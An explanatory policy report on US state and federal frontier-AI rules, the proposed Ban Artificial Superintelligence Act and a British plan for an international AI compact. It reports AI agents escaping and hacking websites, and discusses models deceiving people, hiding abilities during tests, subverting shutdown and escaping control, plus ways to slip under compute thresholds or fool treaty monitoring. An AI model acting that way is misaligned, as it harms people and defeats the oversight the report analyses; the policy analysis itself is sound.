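The argument for preemption would become much stronger if states adopted the newer proposals. If New York limited computing power and California capped the use of AI in AI research, a developer working in both states would have to follow both limits, and neither legislature would have considered their combined effect. State legislators also accept the case for uniform rules within their own borders. S.B. 53 stops California cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois bill reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

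Defenders of state laws answer that states have to act while Congress does not. Newsom's order cites "inaction by Congress", and the 2025 moratorium supports this complaint because it would have removed rules for frontier developers without replacing them. The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the state duties it removes.

States can also try out rules before Congress applies them nationwide, and CSIS calls them test beds. Illinois's audit requirement reappeared in a stronger form in the June draft soon after the state's legislators passed it. But the idea was still untested when Congress borrowed it, and Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. California will start publishing yearly summaries of incidents in 2027, with companies' names removed. New York has opened a centre to test AI models, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points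 out that it can study only what companies disclose publicly.

The two arguments also conflict, because the more closely states copy one another, the less their laws cost companies and the less anyone learns from comparing them. Congress could reasonably standardise forms and reporting deadlines, where differences between states add costs and there is little to learn from them, while leaving states free to require stricter audits. S.B. 53 already allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, which could reduce duplication. Illinois has a similar clause, but it applies only if the federal rules also require equivalent audits.

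### What the November elections change

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. If they all vote together from January, they will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

Democrats can now keep a bill like the 2025 moratorium from reaching a vote, but they cannot easily pass strict rules over Trump's objection. A compromise would probably preempt some state laws in return for binding federal duties. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act makes that exchange less attractive to Republicans, and Obernolte has not agreed to it. The original bill still has support in both parties, with 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New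 Congress* (2026).

Narrower bills may have better prospects. Crowell & Moring describes two that would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy sponsor one, and Trahan sponsors the other. The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 53 as a state senator and wants federal safety standards with fines and independent checks.

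States may still move faster. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. If several of those states pass their own frontier AI laws, companies will have more reason to accept a strict federal law in return for preemption.

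## The bill to ban artificial superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a crime to develop AI beyond a certain point, whereas the FRONTIER Act and the state laws let companies build ever more capable AI as long as they manage the risks. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538.

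### A ban, a pause and a new department

The permanent ban covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It also covers AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

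A second prohibition applies to systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system needs only one to be illegal, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). They include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
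- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also lists subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous ability. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing or funding a precursor system, or deploying one inside or outside a company. It would therefore have prohibited the research model in OpenAI's July test before its agents attacked anyone.

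The pause would apply to advanced systems, which the bill identifies by a threshold of 10^25 training operations, the same threshold the EU uses for systemic risk. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit a plan before developing an advanced model and get the department's final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

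Because the pause ends when the rules are ready, its length would depend on the president, who would choose the head of the department. A president who wanted superintelligence could have weak rules written quickly, while one who opposed AI could leave the rules unfinished for years. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A fixed end date, which only Congress could extend, would limit the president's power over the length of the pause.

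People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the prison term could apply to certain company decision-makers and to people acting on their own, and that recklessness would be enough for it to apply. Companies could forfeit assets and face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as being forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

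### Defining AGI and superintelligence

With penalties this severe, companies need to know what is illegal, but legislators do not agree on where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. According to BillTrack50, S. 2604, a 2025 Senate bill on AI and national defence, defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, describes superintelligence in similar words, as AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks.

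That wording might have banned products already on sale. *Superintelligence is already here, today*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, argues that AI can now do most kinds of mental work that only people could do before. Under the version introduced 20 days later, AI counts as superintelligence only if it exceeds people across most domains.

According to LegisLetter, Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act describes superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control. A loose description does less harm in that bill than in one that imposes prison sentences, because it helps officials decide what to study.

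*AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, defines superintelligence more strictly, as AI that is "much better than the best human at every cognitive task" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*). This definition specifies which humans to compare the AI with, while "exceeds human cognitive performance" does not. Many models already outperform an average adult at law, medicine and programming, but outperforming the best lawyer, doctor and programmer is much harder.

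However, a ban based on the stricter definition could come too late. Noahpinion points out that people took over the planet despite having worse short-term memories than chimpanzees. An AI system could likewise be dangerous even if it remained worse than people at some tasks.

### Three difficult cases

Suppose a model can prove theorems that no mathematician can, but cannot run a business. It would probably be legal under the main definition, because mathematics is only one domain. This would be less certain if it were also better than people at physics, cryptography and software design, since there is no agreed way to count domains. The precursor rule could still ban the model if its mathematics led to much faster methods for training AI.

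A company might run 1,000 agents that are each worse than a human expert but together design better products and strategies than any human organisation. The company could argue that it has 1,000 separate systems, each of them legal. Prosecutors could reply that the team is one system, much as the EU's draft guidelines combine agents whose results feed into a single decision. If a customer assembled the team from agents bought separately, or the agents found one another on their own, as OpenAI's did in July, a court would also have to decide who had developed the superintelligence.

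The hardest case is a model that only matches people but works a thousand times faster. It could do 2,000 hours of work, roughly a year's work for one person, in two hours. The model would exceed people if a court compared how much work each could finish in a week, but not if it compared the quality of each answer. The September 3 wording would have covered this model either way because it included AI that matched people.

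The precursor rule would probably settle this case too, since such a model could greatly accelerate AI research. Prosecutors might rarely need the definition of superintelligence, because one listed trait would be much easier to prove.

### Would the bill outlaw models already in use?

Reason objects that the precursor rule would criminalise today's AI for what future AI might do. The sponsors' press release supports the claim that the rule would apply to today's AI. It describes current models as able to hack into computers and to automate research that produces smarter AI, and both abilities are on the bill's list.

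Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. Lawyers could dispute whether this "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that can "automate" it, with no such qualifier. The trait of deceiving people could be broader still, because it could cover harmless programs such as one that bluffs at poker.

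Supporters could answer that the bill is meant to stop some existing abilities. Casar said it would immediately halt AI that can develop biochemical weapons or build new AI in place of people. He also said that it would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. But this reassurance does not help users of a medical model that also has a precursor trait.

The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after changing it. Some of these would be hard to remove without damaging useful ones. For example, a model uses much of the same skill to find a flaw in a hospital's software whether it is helping the hospital or an attacker.

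In November, Casar suggested a narrower alternative, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. It could avoid restricting most chatbots, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement, a phrase the larger bill uses once and never defines. A useful definition would have to distinguish a programmer who accepts a few lines of AI-written code from an AI system that chooses experiments, runs them and trains its successor.

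### Four ways to draw a legal line

Congress could define the AI it wants to restrict by training compute, measured capability, developer size or a regulator's judgement. Each definition would cover different companies.

Capability is the measure closest to the danger. But a company can fully test a model only once it exists, and by then the company may already have committed a crime by developing it. A model may also hide its abilities during a test. If the law names a particular test, developers can train their models to score just below the limit.

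A developer's revenue and spending are easier to check, and a rule based on them spares small companies. But they are a weak indicator of what a model can do. A 20-person firm that downloaded a powerful model could be as dangerous as the company that spent $1 billion training it. Size is therefore a sensible basis for deciding who must pay for an expensive audit, but a poor one for deciding which systems to ban.

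A regulator can consider all of this evidence and react to surprises, as the European Commission can when it designates a model below the EU's threshold. The disadvantage is that a company may not know the standard until officials apply it, as the June order against Anthropic showed. This is especially serious for a criminal ban, because American courts can strike down criminal laws too vague for people to know what they prohibit.

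### How a model can slip under a compute threshold

Compute is the easiest of the four to measure before a model exists, but a fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose that in 2026 it takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model that can plan a serious cyberattack, and that better algorithms reduce this by a factor of three each year:

| Year | Operations needed for the same ability | Above 10^25? |
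|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 2028 | 4.4 × 10^24 | No |

By 2028 a company could train an equally dangerous model without reaching the threshold. Congress could compensate by lowering the threshold by a factor of three each year. After four years the threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^23, close to the figure the EU uses to identify general-purpose models. Officials would then have to supervise many ordinary developers.

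Companies can also use more computing power after training, for instance by letting a model work longer on each question. Suppose using ten times as much computation per answer improves a model as much as tripling the computation used to train it. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would then perform like one trained with 2.4 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold, but would legally remain below it. A law can count later rounds of training towards the total, but a developer cannot know in advance how much computation customers will use.

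Adding a cost threshold does not solve the problem. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models only if they exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Its cost threshold would have weakened as computing became cheaper, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act.

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they work well as a first filter. A company knows roughly how much computation it plans to use, and officials can check its figures against its chips and electricity bills. Most developers can tell that they are exempt without paying for any tests. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the drawback is an unnecessary review. Tests can then identify the dangerous models among those above the threshold.

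This makes 10^25 a reasonable trigger for the bill's review process, provided that officials can also examine smaller models. The sponsors do not use the threshold to define superintelligence, and it would be a bad definition. A developer that stays below the threshold could still be prosecuted, because a small model could have a precursor trait.

### Is loss of control likely enough?

The argument for a ban has four premises: the risk of people losing control of superintelligence is high enough to justify a ban, nobody currently knows how to prevent this, a government can enforce a ban, and rival countries will accept one too.

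The evidence for the first premise consists of incidents and expert forecasts. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Zvi considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will lose control in 2027. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, though this figure may include dangers other than loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026)).

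Many of these forecasts assume that AI will soon speed up its own development. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains the reasoning of Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought. The biggest advances in AI may come from fewer than 100 top researchers, but a company whose AI could do their work could run thousands or millions of copies, each helping to build a better successor. Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60% chance that AI will be able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*

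The futurist Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, replies that this feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. In a simplified version of the argument, each improvement in AI leads to another only a fifth as large. A 10% improvement would produce another 2%, then 0.4%, and the total would never exceed 12.5%. For the loop to sustain itself, each improvement would have to produce another at least as large.

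Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and still expects very rapid progress. If he is right, there is more time to develop safeguards, which weakens the case for an immediate ban. But a system that takes 15 years to surpass people could be as hard to control as one that takes 15 months.

The other objection is that the benefits are worth the risk. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, argues that more capable AI could accelerate medical research, raise productivity and reduce costs for families. This argument is strong against a long pause or a broad precursor rule, but weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, since researchers could still use less capable AI to develop drugs. Its strength also depends on how long the ban lasts. People would die if a ban delayed a cure by five years, but nobody would benefit from the cure if superintelligence ended human life.

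### Could anyone keep control?

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their safeguards fall behind, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. It also notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' escape in July. A company that cannot promptly notice what its current agents are doing has not shown that it could control much more capable ones.

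Opponents of a ban can accept this and still favor slowing AI development. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, joined researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in proposing limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow. InfoCom reports that they also want auditors inside the companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI is doing, and the power to stop dangerous experiments. These measures would produce more evidence than a total ban about whether control is improving. A rule against possessing precursor systems could also stop safety researchers from studying how AI deceives people.

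However, limits on speed help only if safety researchers use the extra time well. Zvi has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027. That supports prohibiting superintelligence now, but not necessarily forever. Congress could write a ban that ends once developers meet a demanding standard of proof, rather than a permanent ban that a later Congress would have to repeal.

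### Could governments enforce a ban?

At present, training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and large numbers of specialised chips, which are difficult to hide. Only a few companies can afford them, and their employees could report violations. The threat of 20 years in prison would also give executives a strong reason to obey.

Enforcement would become harder over time. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of three each year, a project that needs 10^27 operations today would need only 10^25 about four years later, so many more organisations could attempt it. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect, because a bomb requires rare materials and model weights are a file that anyone can copy. A ban on possession would be almost impossible to enforce against everyone who had already downloaded a model with a precursor trait.

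A ban can be useful without stopping everyone. The largest companies are the most likely to build superintelligence first, and they have the most to lose from breaking the law. Stopping them could delay it by years. A long delay is therefore more realistic than the permanent ban in the bill's title, and it would still be valuable if governments and researchers used it well.

An American ban could also let China take the lead, so Casar's critics want an international agreement first. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union. The bill would make a worldwide ban a goal of American foreign policy.

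### Supporters, opponents and prospects

Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, according to the Associated Press. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objects to taking that gamble. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Both have direct knowledge of the technology and support a law that could put their employers out of business, though they do not speak for most of their colleagues.

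Some people who share the sponsors' concern still oppose a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The new department also faces resistance. On 1 and 2 September, the G20 countries endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast.

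A similar bill is before the British Parliament. ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted it to ban superintelligence in Britain and restrict its precursors (*UK ASI Draft Bill*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law because it gets little parliamentary time (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

The American bill was still in committee in November and will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first, which is very unlikely. But public pressure is growing. In the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Casar thinks his narrower bill on recursive self-improvement could attract some Republicans in the new Congress.

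## Britain's proposed international agreement on AI

If one country bans AI systems or requires licences for them, developers elsewhere can still continue. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he wanted the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on safeguards for AI. He hopes its leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027.

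Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It was "highly uncertain" about this, but saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

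### What the compact would cover

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- Human oversight: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Disclosure: developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent checks: outside experts can examine how developers manage those risks.
- Beneficial use: AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

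The middle two aims resemble duties that large developers already have in the EU and, in part, in some American states. The main change for these developers would be that their Chinese competitors had similar duties. The last aim is so general that almost any government could claim to meet it.

The statement does not specify which models the compact would cover, who would check compliance or whether it would be binding. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico analysis, reports that few people know what form the compact will take. Some officials favour two stages, in which countries would first agree on technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, and might then negotiate a formal agreement.

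The institute is due to publish details of the standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. But Andrew Strait, who worked at the institute until August, thinks fully developed standards would take years. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

Britain also plans to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes sense for limits on training, which could drive developers abroad, but less sense for incident reports, which Britain could require now from companies that operate there.

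### How governments and companies responded

In September, before the proposal had a name, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, as Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) adds that Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

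This matters because the G20 works by consensus. All its members, including Britain, had endorsed September's US-proposed principles against creating new AI regulators (The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026)). The compact need not contradict these non-binding principles, because existing bodies could check developers.

China sounds more favourable. On 19 November Xi Jinping told Trump that their two countries should cooperate to ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign ministry called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "exclusive groupings" in response to an American-led pact on AI supply chains that Britain had just signed, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026).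 None of these statements commits China to limiting its own developers or admitting inspectors.

Other governments have moved ahead of Britain. Twenty-two countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, backed a declaration in September, led by Norway and Finland, that proposed global oversight of frontier AI. Burnham did not sign it but said his G20 plan would bring in such initiatives. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, saw no reason for Britain to stay out.

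Burnham called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. Downing Street has published what he asked them but not their answers. AI executives had already proposed common international standards at the G7 summit in June, which companies would help oversee. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that governments and civil society also help write the standards.

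Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also joined a voluntary accord with the Trump administration. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The administration therefore seems to object less to independent checks than to other countries having a say in them.

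### Why one country's rules may not be enough

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, told the United Nations that OpenAI's agents had hacked the website of Medicare, his country's public health insurance scheme, and stolen health data. Australia could not have set the rules for tests in a Californian laboratory. Even the EU's market rules and American export controls do not reach a foreign laboratory that needs neither access to the EU market nor American exports.

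Countries with leading laboratories may also fear that slowing down alone would let a rival overtake them. In the table below, two countries choose between restraining AI development and racing. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to country A, and the second is its value to country B.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

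Both countries like joint restraint best, but restraining alone is the worst outcome for either. If country A sees a 70% chance that country B will restrain itself, restraint is worth 3.1 to A on average (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) and racing only 2.7. If A sees a 40% chance, restraint is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4. The break-even point is 50%, so two countries that both want restraint may still race because neither trusts the other enough. A reliable way to check on each other would solve this problem.

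Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner gains a lasting military advantage. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust is no longer enough, and cheating must also be penalized. If a country caught cheating loses 4 points, cheating on a partner that restrains is worth less than the 4 points from mutual restraint once the chance of being caught exceeds 25%. Inspections could therefore work even if they were far from perfect, provided that the penalty is enforced.

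### When the race argument is wrong

The leading country may not prefer joint restraint. After meeting Xi in September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A government with that view would prefer racing to anything in the top row, so better inspections would not change its choice.

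The table also holds only if the winner of a race controls what it has built. If no one could control superintelligence, a country would gain nothing by building it first. Governments that disagree about whether it can be controlled need shared evidence about the danger more than they need inspectors.

Many safety rules hardly affect the race between countries to develop AI. A country benefits from making its laboratories contain their agents and protect model weights from theft, even if no other country does the same. Protecting the weights may even strengthen its lead, because rivals find it harder to steal its models. The fear of falling behind is a reason to hesitate over limits on training, but not a good reason to avoid requiring incident reports.

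Considering only two countries is also a simplification, since companies make many of the decisions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the companies. A national law like the one Amodei wants could bind all the companies in one country, but no authority can bind both the United States and China.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

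On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

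As Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter asks governments to prepare ways of coordinating in case they need them, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. This modest request has a strong rationale, because governments in an emergency would not have years to invent inspection methods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said around the same time that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt.

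The signatories work for companies that could benefit if a slowdown preserved their lead. But many of them know better than outsiders how much AI research is already automated, and a pause could cost them money.

### Shared principles

A list of principles is the easiest agreement to reach. In 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI's opportunities and risks. Two years later, Britain and the United States refused to sign another declaration in Paris.

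Principles can give officials a common vocabulary and embarrass governments that do nothing. But two governments can both endorse "human control" while one requires a person to approve each important action and the other requires only that somebody can switch the system off. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact with similar aims at the G20 in November 2025 (Deccan Herald's *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI*), and a year later Britain is still proposing one.

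### Mutual recognition of tests and incident reports

Under mutual recognition, countries keep their own laws but accept one another's evidence. If Britain's institute tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Japan and Germany could rely on the result. A developer could file one incident report, and the authority that received it would pass it on to the others.

Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that countries can make their rules work together without adopting the same regulatory model. The approach would save small countries from building their own laboratories and spare companies repeated tests. It could also reveal patterns that no country would see alone, such as agents escaping in the same way in three countries.

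Its weakness is that the quality of a test depends on who runs it. The American government's testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. If every country had to accept every other country's results, a developer could choose the most lenient tester. Members would need minimum standards and the right to repeat any test they doubted.

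Testers also need access to the models. In September the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American testers had cleared them, according to mitk.am's Armenian version of a Politico article. Officials wanted to make sure the models did not threaten American systems. If a government can delay access whenever it sees a security risk, its partners may not have a model when they most need to test it.

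Even so, this is the most promising design for the compact, because a few willing countries could start without the whole G20. Sharing incident reports would be the best first step, since it reveals much less than handing over a model.

### A treaty that limits training

A binding treaty could set a maximum size for training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a published draft with commentary, would prohibit large-scale training and let inspectors continuously monitor chip use at declared computing sites.

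Inspectors could count many of the most advanced AI chips from sales records, because only a few factories make them. The count would miss smuggled chips and chips hidden before the treaty began. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats finding secret data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, as a separate task from checking declared chips and data centres.

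Even a complete count of chips would not show what they were doing. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and can account for the work of 90% of them. If each of the other 10,000 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 29 days, so a small gap in the accounts can hide the training of a very large model.

Inspecting data centres could close some of these gaps. The draft treaty would let inspectors measure electricity use, heat and network traffic, and it cites the constant surveillance that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses at nuclear sites. But chips also use a lot of power when they answer customers' questions, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a government that controlled a data centre might disguise training as this ordinary use.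 Limiting the speed of connections between chips could make large training runs impractical while still allowing a chatbot to work, but this has many drawbacks.

A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. If methods for doing this improve, inspectors may need to monitor data centres with only a few hundred chips. The treaty would then affect universities and ordinary businesses as well as frontier laboratories.

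The closest check is to monitor the training runs. Chips could keep secure logs of their work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the calculations to see whether the results matched. They could then compare the total declared work with an estimate based on electricity use. These checks could expose a false description of a known run, but not a run at a secret site. Countries would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the logs, and developers would worry about inspectors stealing their methods.

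Like any compute threshold, the limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved, which would bring more sites under inspection each year.

Together, the methods would be much better at catching a large project in a known data centre than a slow one spread across many small sites. That may be enough to deter a country that would gain only a little from cheating. It would be less reassuring if one secret project could give a country a decisive advantage, because penalties might no longer work afterwards.

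### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations has two new bodies that could help countries agree on the facts. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China 15% (dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*). It also warned that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI.

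The panel covered in WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) found that more than 40 frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines for AI already exist, but that people rarely test whether they work. Britain's compact could easily become another untested framework. The panel also restated Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and the technology is hard to control once they are clear.

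The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July. Countries without frontier developers can use it to raise concerns, including the fear of falling permanently behind, but it cannot impose rules.

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) objects that the panel's supposedly neutral science contains political choices. The panel worries that a few companies hold too much power, but it also encourages poorer countries to adopt AI quickly, which could make them more dependent on those companies. The criticism applies better to the panel's advice on development than to its findings about control.

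### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, show how slowly a binding agreement can progress. Countries have discussed these weapons for 13 years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention already has protocols on mines and blinding lasers, so countries can agree on rules for specific weapons.

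By November 2026 a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules, but not on whether they would be binding (News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting formal negotiations on a binding agreement at that month's review conference. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Ukrainian site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia deliberately dragged out the talks.

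The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate to spend two more years on an agreement. The convention works by consensus, and a few delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the text uses "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts will also recommend whether the agreement should be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). Both are right, but armies can keep deploying the weapons in the meantime.

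Two days before the conference ended, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). But in Geneva, the United States still opposed binding rules.

The Manchester Compact faces the same obstacle, since the G20 also needs consensus and includes both the United States and Russia. One person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the government might need something like a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could share tests and incident reports, but it could do little to limit training. Without the United States and China, its members would have at most about a tenth of the computing power that the UN panel counted.
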